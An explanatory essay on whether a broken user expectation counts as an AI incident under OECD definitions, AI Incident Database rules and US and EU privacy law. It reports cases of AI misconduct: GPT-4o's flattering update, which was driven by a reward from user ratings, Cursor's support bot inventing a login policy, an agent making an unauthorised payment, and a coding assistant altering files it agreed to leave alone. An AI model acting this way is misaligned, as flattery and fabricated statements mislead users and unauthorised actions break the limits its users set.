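# When a broken user expectation counts as an AI incident

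## What is an AI incident, and what does it mean to break a user's expectation?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system helps to cause harm. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, a welfare agency's software cuts off families who qualify for support, or a fraudster clones a voice and tricks a pensioner out of her savings. Researchers and governments keep records of such events, as aviation authorities do of crashes, because people who know how a system failed have a better chance of preventing the next failure. In some places, the law also requires companies that build AI systems to report the worst cases.

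Nearly every definition of "AI incident" starts from harm, which people tend to picture as injury, financial loss or property damage. Many AI failures involve none of these. Suppose a note-taking app promises to delete the recording of a meeting once it has produced a transcript, but then keeps the recording. Nobody leaks it or listens to it, and the user loses no money, but her expectation has been broken. A user's expectation is broken when an AI system, or the company that provides it, acts contrary to what the user was entitled to expect. Whether this is also an AI incident depends on how broadly one defines harm.

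### The OECD's definition

The usual reference point comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

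- (a) injury or other harm to the health of a person or a group;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The list is broader than it looks. In their notes on the wording, Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under (a), damage to an individual's reputation under (c) and financial loss under (d). Misuse counts as use. A malfunction isn't required, so a system that works exactly as its makers intended can still cause an incident. This matters for the note-taking app, which may keep recordings by design.

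A separate term, "AI hazard", covers potential harm. It means an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" involving any of the same four harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses both definitions unchanged in a 29-item template that the OECD offers to governments for incident reports.

*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), the survey of existing standards and laws that preceded the definition, illustrates the terms with self-driving cars that are on sale with a known defect. The defect is a hazard, a known way the system could cause harm, with no harmful event yet on record. If one of the cars then fails to stop at a junction, that is an event, something that happened at a particular time and place. If the car hits nothing only because the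 road happened to be empty, the event is a near miss, or near harm. If it breaks a pedestrian's leg, the broken leg is the harm and the event is an incident. If the pedestrian dies, the event is a serious incident, the narrower class that laws usually single out for compulsory reporting.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system, such as luck or a bystander, prevented the harm. If the car's own emergency brake stops it in time, the safety measures worked and the event is not a near miss. The OECD's experts first treated near misses as a separate category, then later classed them as hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when an event had come close enough to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases run by a non-profit organisation, counts near harm as an incident, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*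 (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The car at the empty junction is therefore a hazard under the OECD's scheme and an incident under the database's.

### Three senses of "expectation"

People use the word for at least three different things, and an event can break one of them while leaving the others whole.

Sometimes an expectation is just a prediction of what will happen. Users base predictions on habit, hearsay and experience with other products, and these predictions are often wrong without anyone noticing. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* compared 195 Facebook users' beliefs about their privacy settings with the actual settings. Every participant had at least one mismatch, and many had several, often because they expected more restrictive settings. If a wrong prediction were enough for an incident, all 195 would have had one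 without Facebook doing anything new.

An expectation can also rest on a promise. The evidence is then what the provider told its users in the terms of service, an advertisement or on-screen text. A particular user's beliefs matter little, because a company that breaks its terms has broken a promise even to the many users who never read them.

The last sense is the reasonable expectation, which is what an ordinary person in the user's position would be justified in expecting, whether or not anyone promised it. American privacy enforcement shows how far this can differ from what was promised. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) study the privacy cases of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They find that the agency has built up baseline protections that go beyond holding companies to their written privacy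 promises, which they say is commonly seen as all it does. They argue that these protections could grow into a regime centred on what consumers expect, a step they call "From Broken Promises to Broken Expectations".

One of the three senses can easily apply without the others. Suppose the note-taking app's terms instead say that recordings are deleted within 30 days, and the small print lets the company share them with contractors. If a colleague has told a user that deletion is instant, her prediction is false from the first evening, but the company has done nothing wrong. If the recording is still on the server on day 31, the company has broken a promise, even to a customer who never thought about it. If a contractor listens to a recorded medical appointment in the first week, the company has kept to its terms, but few ordinary people would have expected a stranger to be listening.

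Someone is entitled to an expectation only if it rests on a promise or a good reason, not just on a prediction, however sincere. Working out what an ordinary user would be justified in expecting from a chatbot is much harder, and the evidence (terms of service, surveys, the behaviour of similar products) can conflict.

### What happens to the user afterwards

A broken expectation can have very different consequences. To see this, we can compare three possible outcomes with the OECD's list, using the app as first described, which promised to delete each recording after transcription.

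| What follows when the app keeps the recording | Does the OECD's list of harms cover it? |
|---|---|
| The recording leaks, and the user's employer dismisses her for what she said | Yes. Lost income falls under (d) and a damaged reputation under (c) |
| The user comes across the recording and deletes it, and nothing else follows | Only under (c), if keeping it violated a right or breached a law that protects one |
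| The user never finds out | Only under (c), on the same condition |

The leak is the easy case because the broken expectation leads to losses that would count regardless of their cause. Distress could also count, since a user who becomes ill with worry after discovering the recording has suffered harm to her health, which (a) covers. Perset and Aranda don't say how much distress is enough, but annoyance or a sense of betrayal alone probably isn't.

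Without any such loss, the case counts as an incident only if it falls under the clause about rights and legal obligations. That clause covers privacy fairly well. In the European Union, data protection law is meant to protect a fundamental right, so a company that keeps recordings without a lawful ground breaches the kind of obligation that (c) describes, whether or not the user knows. In the 2023 survey, Perset and colleagues give the example of an employer that uses facial recognition to monitor staff without their knowledge or consent, a potential violation of rules on lawful and transparent use, and they include it under "AI incidents". Those employees might lose nothing and never learn of the monitoring. Calo's *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* makes a related point, that a privacy violation and a privacy harm can each occur without the other. In his terms, the OECD's clause treats a violation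 as a harm.

Away from privacy the hook gives way. Imagine a coding assistant that agrees to leave a folder alone, rewrites the files in it anyway, and then puts everything back. The user was entitled to expect that it would keep its hands off, but no fundamental, labour or intellectual property right is at stake, and the files are intact. Or take a free chatbot whose provider advertises its best model and quietly sends half the questions to a cheaper one. Consumer law may well forbid that. It is much less clear that a rule against misleading advertising is one of the laws the OECD had in mind. (If the customers were paying, one could call the overpayment a financial loss and bring it under (d), but then there is a further loss after all.)

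Such events may still qualify as hazards under the OECD's scheme. A coding assistant that ignores an instruction could later delete something valuable, and the stored recording could leak. But the hazard label describes only what might happen next. It leaves out any wrong the user has already suffered, and it doesn't apply where no plausible path leads to one of the four harms.

The experts who advised the OECD disagreed about how much weight to give the rights clause. One early draft named privacy and non-discrimination, but the final text refers to rights in general. According to Perset and colleagues, workshop participants wanted harm to include infringements of rights as well as tangible damage, while admitting that evidence for intangible harm is hard to produce. Several proposed concentrating on infringements with legal precedent. Others warned against identifying incidents by violated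 rights at all, because tangible harm can be difficult to demonstrate. This warning is strongest when the user never finds out about the violation, since nobody complains and there is no loss to point to. The reference to legal obligations partly addresses the problem, because an investigator can establish from a company's own records that it kept data it had a duty to delete, without needing a customer complaint.

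Some definitions of an incident don't mention harm. An international systems engineering standard quoted in the 2023 survey counts any "anomalous or unexpected event" in the life of a product or service. The EU's rules on medical devices count any malfunction, and even inadequate information from the manufacturer. Definitions like these would include the coding assistant case, but also an enormous number of trivial faults. The engineering standard's wording also doesn't specify whether the event must be unexpected to the engineers or to the customers.

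### Why the label matters

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition of an AI incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate.

The OECD runs a public monitor that gathers AI-related events from the news, so it can't record a broken expectation that nobody discovers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models use the definitions above to sort about 1,000 such events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the monitor keeps only the incidents and hazards. The models also classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. A company's secret store of recordings would therefore enter the monitor as an incident only if journalists found out about it and most of their articles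 appeared to describe a violated right.

Collections of AI incidents built on different rules have very different contents. The OECD's monitor listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July, after adding 148 entries in three months. Definitions explain only part of that gap, since the monitor mixes hazards with incidents and works automatically, while human editors maintain the database. Still, any estimate of how often AI systems let their users down depends on which collection is used, and investigators can hardly look for patterns in events that neither one recorded.

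The definition of an incident matters more when companies have a duty to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven choices in designing a reporting system, including which types of incident people must report and how far a risk must have materialised. Legislators have mostly defined narrower classes, such as the "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, and set deadlines for reporting them. If a company's broken promise falls outside the legal class, that law may not require the company to tell anyone.

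Incident databases, privacy law and the frameworks that software companies use to rate bugs already define what counts as harm, for different purposes.

Editors of incident databases need a test for which reports to accept. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) traces that database partly to the CVE programme, a public catalogue of known security flaws in software, and gives the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. A collection that included every glitch would be useless for that purpose. Aviation has clear definitions, but there are no agreed definitions of "artificial intelligence" or the harms it causes, so the AI Incident Database's editors accept or reject reports under rules that they expand as new cases come in.

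In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) explain that plaintiffs in most American tort and contract cases must show that they were harmed, and that federal courts also require harm for standing, the right to bring a case. Judges have sometimes added a harm requirement to statutes that contain none. Citron and Solove classify "thwarted expectations" as a type of privacy harm, but courts have declined to recognise it as one.

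Software companies have the simpler problem of receiving reports of more defects than they can fix at once. They use a bug-severity framework to score defects, usually by the damage each could do, and decide which to fix first. A defect can therefore get the highest score before it has hurt anybody.

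## Do incident databases record a broken expectation as harm?

Incident databases mostly don't record a broken expectation alone as harm. Their editors accept cases in which an AI system let its users down, but usually only if something else also happened, such as somebody losing money, becoming ill or having to deal with a false document in court. Privacy is the main exception, because the intrusion itself can be the harm.

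The AI Incident Database is the best place to see how incident databases treat broken expectations, because its editors publish their rules. The latest version, from October 2026, covers many borderline cases.

### The five questions

To count as an incident here, an event needs an AI system that played an important part and an allegation that it harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. An allegation is enough because the editors record public claims of harm and don't rule on whether each claim is true. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask five questions about a new report:

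1. Did a specific event happen? A general risk, trend or criticism isn't enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model can remain unknown.
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harmful event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm? The editor must be able to name who or what suffered, and the effect has to be worse than an everyday nuisance.
5. Is the evidence good enough? A single source will do if it bears out the main facts.

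Editors answer the third question with a "but-for" test, which lawyers also use to establish causes. An event is not an AI incident if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. The AI has to be part of the mechanism, but it need not be the only or main cause. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data because of conventional access controls. That falls outside the database, since no AI component caused the exposure.

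This makes it hard to classify the note-taking app that keeps recordings it promised to delete. The AI writes the transcript, but keeping or deleting the audio is ordinary storage, which a company can get wrong without any AI. An editor could still include the case, because the guide treats interfaces, databases and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, but the access-controls example suggests excluding it. The coding assistant that rewrites a folder it agreed to leave alone doesn't raise this problem, because the AI did the rewriting. The OECD's list of harms gave the opposite result, since it could cover the app under privacy rights but included little that applied to the folder's owner.

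Near harm also counts under the fourth question, provided that something outside the system prevented the harm. A coding assistant that deletes a folder has probably caused near harm if the user's own backup saves the files, but not if the assistant's built-in undo function restores them. Few broken expectations qualify this way, because in most of them the system lets the user down and nothing outside it intervenes.

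### Harm and "ordinary friction"

The database's threshold for harm is not high. A court filing that someone later corrects, an unjustified account suspension or a short-lived injury to a person's reputation may all qualify. Atherton and McGregor want to exclude "ordinary friction", such as a user's annoyance, a product that fails to answer or a service that goes offline, even for thousands of people. An event counts if it had "a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction".

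The guide describes three ways in which AI systems cause incidents: misuse, failure and security breaches. In a failure, a system does something harmful that is contrary to "the intended task or reasonable expectations". This definition applies even when no promise was made, but only if the system does something harmful. A broken expectation doesn't count as harm by itself, though it can explain how the harm came about.

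The guide gives the example of a legal drafting tool that makes up court decisions. A lawyer using it is surely entitled to expect real cases, so the tool breaks that expectation as soon as it produces a fake one. Under the guide, this is normally not yet an incident. If the lawyer spots the fake citation in a private draft, editors treat it as a product error or an "issue". A fake citation becomes an incident when the lawyer files it in court, because the other parties and the judge then have to deal with it.

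The rule for chatbots follows the same pattern. A false or offensive answer is not automatically an incident. Editors look for signs that it had some effect:

- someone relied on the answer;
- the harmful interaction happened repeatedly;
- the system disclosed private information;
- it took an action without authority;
- it imposed a material procedural burden on someone;
- it caused psychological injury;
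- it started a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm.

Disclosure and unauthorised action are each usually a broken expectation in themselves, and the guide doesn't say that any further loss must follow. The new records that Atherton lists for April and May 2025 include one in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, reportedly made an unauthorised payment of $31.43. That loss was small, but it is less clear whether an editor would accept an unauthorised action that caused no loss at all. An editor who applied the friction rule strictly would probably reject the case of the coding assistant that rewrites the folder and then puts everything back.

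The guide's exclusions are presumptions, and editors may depart from a rule if following it would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

### Issues and variants

Reports that fail the test can still enter the database as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after such reports had built up in the review queue. They called their definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that a risk has to turn into an actual harm. One of their example reports described how small changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system. The report was worth keeping, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a real road.

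An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This doesn't describe most broken expectations well either. When a customer receives a false answer and loses nothing, the event has already happened and she knows about it, so the only open question is whether to call it harm.

The same paper introduced "variants", which are separate incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to produce too many bad outputs for editors to write up each one from scratch. They also wanted to collect many inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could use them in safety tests. Variants could suit broken expectations well, because a fault in a popular chatbot tends to let many people down in the same way, but each variant is still an incident and so needs a harm of its own.

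### Privacy and Epistemic integrity

Editors also record who or what an incident harmed. This is usually a group of people, but it can be an "interest". Two of the interests in the guide are close to what users expect from an AI system.

Editors use the label Privacy when an incident itself intrudes on, exposes or materially degrades someone's privacy, and they don't need to show that it led to further harm. Incident 1101, in Atherton's list for June and July 2025, is about Meta's AI app, which reportedly published personal chats "Without Users Fully Realizing". People thought these public conversations were private. The title mentions no further harm, such as a lost job or blackmail. The case also suggests that editors apply the but-for test flexibly, because the app, rather than the language model, publishes the chats.

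Epistemic integrity is the more ambitious label. According to Atherton and McGregor, it applies when an incident makes it materially harder for a particular audience or institution to find out or check what is true. In practice, the label appears on more dramatic cases than a chatbot confidently misleading its users, though one could argue that this also fits the definition. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page links the label to Incident 968, in which a network called Pravda allegedly flooded the internet with pro-Kremlin falsehoods so that chatbots would pick them up. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. The page also links the label to Incident 1814, in which ChatGPT allegedly guided a woman in Seattle through reducing her seizure medication before she died.

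The Pravda record is the more useful of these because its description mentions no injury or financial loss. Chatbot users asked questions and got propaganda they had no reason to expect. So harm to knowledge alone can apparently be enough for a database to record an incident, at least where somebody set out to deceive on a large scale. But the labels only describe what an incident harmed, once an editor has decided that there was one.

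### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, noticed that it logged them out when they switched between devices. They wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", who told them that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that no such policy existed and that "Sam" was an AI support bot that had made up the explanation. The story spread quickly among software developers, and many customers cancelled.

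The logouts were an ordinary inconvenience and would have happened without the bot, but the false policy easily passes the but-for test. It is also a very clear case of a broken expectation, because a customer who asks a company about its rules is entitled to be told its actual rules.

The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1039*, and its title gives the consequence as "Leading to Subscription Cancellations". That further loss fell on Anysphere, which the entry names only as the company that developed and deployed the system. The cancellations therefore don't explain why the entry lists software developers, small businesses that rely on Cursor, and Cursor users as the harmed parties. The description names no loss that any of these customers suffered.

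The editors may have reasoned that customers gave up a useful tool because they believed a false statement. This would count as reliance under the current chatbot rule, though the record is older than the current guide. Another possible reading is that Incident 1039 records a broken expectation, and the cancellations show that people cared about it.

Atherton's roundup for April and May 2025 mentions the case twice, once beside scams as an example of "forged support bots" and once among institutional failures. Calling the bot forged is odd, since it was the company's own. Listing the case as an institutional failure is closer to what went wrong. Atherton describes those failures as a "delegation of judgment to systems that simulate authority without possessing it".

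If nobody had cancelled, the bot would still have given the same people the same false information, but the case would probably not have passed the fourth question.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also published by OpenAI, describes the removed update as "overly flattering or agreeable".

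The cause lay in training, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

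Users had good reason to expect better. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and the company says this document explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Four of the five questions are easy to answer because there was a specific event with known dates, a named system, an obvious role for the AI and an admission from the company. Only the fourth question, about harm, is difficult. OpenAI wrote that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns", including about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it did not identify anyone the update had injured.

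The AI Incident Database seems to have no entry for the update itself. Its entries about GPT-4o describe a man who attempted suicide after the model allegedly reinforced his delusions, and a pastor whom it allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism. *Incident 1253* covers mental health crises among ChatGPT users more generally, including reports of hospitalisation, divorce and death. Atherton discusses flattery at some length, but as a cause of psychological harm. These records also can't simply substitute for an entry on the update, because Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before it.

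The update could reasonably be left out, because the guide excludes "degraded performance" by default and OpenAI dealt with this example of it within days. But the database exists to help prevent repeat failures, and a detailed explanation of how a bad reward signal got past a company's tests seems useful for that.

The editors also accepted Incident 729, from May 2024, about spam and pornographic phrases among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes as single units. The description mentions only what these "could lead to", such as hallucinations and misuse, yet the entry lists OpenAI's users among the harmed parties. Under the current guide, this looks more like an issue than an incident. The update may therefore be absent partly because the rules are stricter now, or perhaps because nobody submitted it.

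### How other collections draw the line

The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage, has a broader scope because it also records hazards. Three of its entries show how this affects cases like GPT-4o.

The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) covers eight lawsuits over the model's overly affirming responses. The entry's explanation is that suicides and other serious mental health harms count as injury, so this case, too, was included because of the flattery's consequences.

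The OECD's *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) concerns two models, o3 and o4-mini, that gave false information in 33% and 48% of cases respectively. The entry's explanation describes this as a malfunction and notes that the article reports no actual harm. The OECD's monitor keeps only incidents and hazards, so the entry is presumably a hazard. Editors at the AI Incident Database would not normally count a poor test result like this as an incident.

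The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) summarises studies by MIT and Stanford rather than reporting a single event. The studies found that chatbots agree with users too much and reinforce false beliefs. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases is an issue, not an incident. The OECD's monitor therefore covers more behaviour that users would object to than the database does, but it doesn't seem to have an entry for the April 2025 update either.

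The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies, includes potential harm in its definition of an incident, so an event can qualify before anyone is injured. This is less helpful when a broken expectation creates no further risk, as when a customer gets a false answer and doesn't mind.

A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer to addressing the problem by separating tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. An editor who uses it can record harm to a user without proof of injury or financial loss. Someone would still have to decide which broken expectations are serious enough to count as intangible harm.

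### What the rules do to the counts

These differences make the collections very hard to compare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The monitor therefore has more than six times as many incidents as the database.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in procedure. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or a long magazine piece that appears weeks after an event can become a new entry. It also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles that describe a general pattern rather than one event. Human editors at the AI Incident Database try to filter these out but don't always succeed.

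Mengesha and colleagues also tried to use both collections to find out how many conversations with US users involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the monitor without duplicates and composite narratives | 1 | 3 |
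| Estimated number of such conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The monitor's 77 entries for 2025 yielded only three cases. The AI Incident Database's 12 entries, by contrast, represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries that described large groups of users or chatbots.

The estimates in the last row are rough because Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's figures on how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. Even if the estimates are ten times too high, the databases contain almost none of these conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt himself is entitled to expect that it won't encourage him. When it does, the exchange is likely to reach a database only if physical harm follows.

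### Broken expectations that nobody notices

A database built on public allegations can't include broken expectations that nobody alleges. This is a serious objection to using one as a record of them, because many are invisible to the people affected. The note-taking app's user may never learn that their recordings still exist, and a chatbot's users can't easily tell that the provider has sent their questions to a cheaper model.

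McGregor and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that whether a case is included mostly depends on whether someone alleges that it meets the criteria. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. A secretly stored recording doesn't get into the database because no one detects the harm.

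Few people submit reports, too. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it. Cursor's invented policy was well suited to this system because customers could compare their experiences on public forums and the story was easy to tell. A bot that gave each customer a slightly different false answer might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

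The editors, Atherton and McGregor, call the database a selective record and warn that it may underrepresent harms that occur inside private organisations or as part of ordinary administration. They add that a country or industry with no entries may still have had incidents. Atherton wrote in 2025 that the data "is bounded by what enters public view", and in his next roundup he referred to "a vast hinterland of harms that remain structurally invisible".

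Better visibility would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI publicly disclosed the flattering update's dates, its likely cause and the warnings the company had overlooked, and few broken expectations will ever be better documented. If companies had to disclose more of them, editors would see many more such cases, but under the friction rule they would still have to reject any in which they found no further consequence.

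## When does privacy law treat a broken expectation as an injury?

American federal courts usually refuse damages for a broken privacy expectation unless something else also happened, such as a stranger receiving the data. Courts in the European Union can award compensation for worry alone, or for loss of control over personal data, but only to people who prove they suffered that harm. Users who never learn that their expectation was broken get little help from either approach.

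Judges have to give reasons for treating some broken expectations as injuries and not others, and the losing side can appeal. Privacy law therefore contains much more detailed arguments about whether a broken expectation hurts anyone than any incident database does.

### Thwarted expectations

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove argue that thwarted expectations undermine people's choices, for example when a company breaks a promise about how it will collect, use or disclose their data. They class this as a harm to autonomy. If someone picks a note-taking app because it promises to delete recordings, the company undermines that choice by keeping them. On this account, the harm occurs when the company breaks its promise, even if the recordings never leak.

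American courts have mostly not treated a broken privacy promise as an injury. When Chase Manhattan Bank sold customers' personal data in violation of its own privacy policy, a New York court found no actual harm because the customers "were merely offered products and services which they were free to decline". When JetBlue shared passenger data with the government, also against its policy, the court held that contract law compensates only economic losses. Google promised to respect users' settings against tracking, then tracked them anyway. Presumably none of those users had planned to sell their data, but they lost because they couldn't show that Google had made it harder to sell.

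Courts' focus on economic loss can also help plaintiffs. Facebook used people's "likes" to promote products to their friends without permission, and a court accepted that this harmed the users because a personal endorsement has a provable market value. This reasoning is just as odd, because most people who object to appearing in an advertisement aren't complaining that they weren't paid.

Plaintiffs have done better when their expectation rested on a statute. One appeals court found a clear injury when Viacom, which owns the children's channel Nickelodeon, unlawfully disclosed to Google which videos people had watched on its website. The judges said a focus on economic loss was misplaced in such cases.

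Citron and Solove argue that contract law could recognise thwarted expectations too, because courts sometimes enforce preferences that have no market value. In one building case, the contractor's unfinished work reduced the property's value by only $3,000, but the court awarded $90,000, the cost of doing the work. They also quote Judge Cardozo's remark in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921) that builders have no general licence to install whatever they regard as "just as good". That case gives their argument little support, however, because the homeowner lost. The builder had fitted a different make of pipe of the same quality, and Cardozo limited the damages to the difference in value, which was almost nothing. Contract law seems to be divided on whether to protect such preferences.

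### The smart oven

James Cooper and Joshua Wright, a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), think that a focus on expectations counts too many things as harms. They criticize the FTC for treating a broken privacy promise as enough for a deception case. In a 2018 book chapter that Citron and Solove quote, they imagine an app that records how people use a smart oven, and a company that improperly shares these records with others. They accept that the sharing is unexpected but deny that it is necessarily a privacy harm. They would leave the problem to the market or the legal system.

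The example works because oven data is so dull that it is hard to say what anyone loses when a marketing firm learns that she roasts a chicken every Sunday. The objection is even stronger if an expectation is just a prediction, since people often predict their privacy wrongly, as the study of Facebook settings showed.

Citron and Solove reply that the market can't discipline the oven company if its customers don't know what it does. Buyers who are completely wrong about where their data goes can't weigh an oven's benefits against its risks, so they can't reward a more careful competitor.

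This is a good reason to stop the company from sharing the data, but it doesn't prove that each oven owner was injured. A regulator could ban the practice because it distorts the market, without deciding whether anyone was worse off. Restricting the rule to promises and reasonable expectations would answer much of the complaint that it is too broad, because it would exclude most of the Facebook mismatches. The oven case would still qualify, since the sharing was improper. Whether it counts as harm depends on whether losing a choice matters when a person loses nothing else.

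### Does the victim have to know?

Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* gives a narrower account that sorts the vast majority of privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, including the anxiety or embarrassment of people who believe someone is watching them. His examples include a landlord secretly recording tenants and the unease that follows a massive data breach. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Calo includes both identity theft and a company's unexpected sale of contact details that leads to spam.

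He compares the two categories to assault and battery. In law, assault is the fear of being hit and battery is the blow. Similarly, people who feel watched are largely afraid of what someone might do with the information.

Expectations matter in Calo's scheme because objective harm includes unanticipated use, but a broken expectation alone isn't a privacy harm. The note-taking app's customer suffers no privacy harm while the recording sits unnoticed on a server. Subjective harm begins when she discovers it and feels watched, and objective harm begins when somebody uses it against her. Calo therefore questions whether a Peeping Tom harms someone who never notices him. He also counts a man's distress at wrongly believing he is under surveillance as a privacy harm, even though it has no perpetrator. He doesn't count risk alone as a privacy harm. Citron and Solove would count the secret recording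 as a harm from the start.

Survey evidence suggests that subjective harm is common. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (Chapman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369 privacy incidents that 151 Americans described in an online survey. The most common type of harm was a loss of psychological safety, which the typology in *Privacy Harms* doesn't include as a category of its own. In 11.7% of the reports, people feared some future harm directly related to the incident. In 13.3%, they felt under surveillance, and many of these people thought their phones were listening to them. Chapman and colleagues say these people are probably wrong about how the tracking works, but take the feeling seriously.

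The survey can't show how often a broken expectation does no harm, because it asked people how each incident had caused "discomfort or harm", which encouraged them to report some. It also left out every violation participants hadn't noticed.

### *Spokeo*: an error that might not matter

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Judges have concluded from this that a plaintiff must show standing, which requires an injury in fact that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The injury must be "particularized", meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally, and "concrete", meaning that it actually exists.

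The US Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) concerns a people search engine whose profile of Thomas Robins described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and plenty of money. Robins said all of this was false. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation.

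An appeals court let Robins proceed because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own legal rights. The Supreme Court sent the case back because this showed only that the injury was personal to him, and the appeals court hadn't asked whether it was also concrete. An intangible injury can be concrete, and judges should consider both Congress's view and whether the harm resembles one courts have traditionally recognised. But a "bare procedural violation" isn't enough. The majority gave the example of a wrong zip code, which could hardly hurt anyone by itself.

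The errors in Robins's profile were arguably much worse than that. Justice Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent that he was unemployed and looking for work, and that he claimed the profile made him appear overqualified. She would have let the case continue without another hearing. The same false profile could harm a jobseeker but not a retired person, so it is difficult to classify an error by its content alone.

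### *TransUnion*: the letter in the drawer

Five years later, the Court applied its test to thousands of people with the same kind of error in their files. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold an add-on that warned businesses when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, but the salesman refused to sell it to him because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy it in her own name.

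Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court reduced the total from over $60 million to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of a group of 8,185 people had no standing to claim damages over false alerts in their credit files that flagged them as possible terrorists. The parties agreed that TransUnion had sent credit reports on only 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the seven months that defined the group. Those 1,853 had standing because telling a business that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. The other 6,332 did not, because nobody had shown that their alerts reached a creditor.

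Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. No matter how insulting the letter is, it doesn't harm anyone until she sends it.

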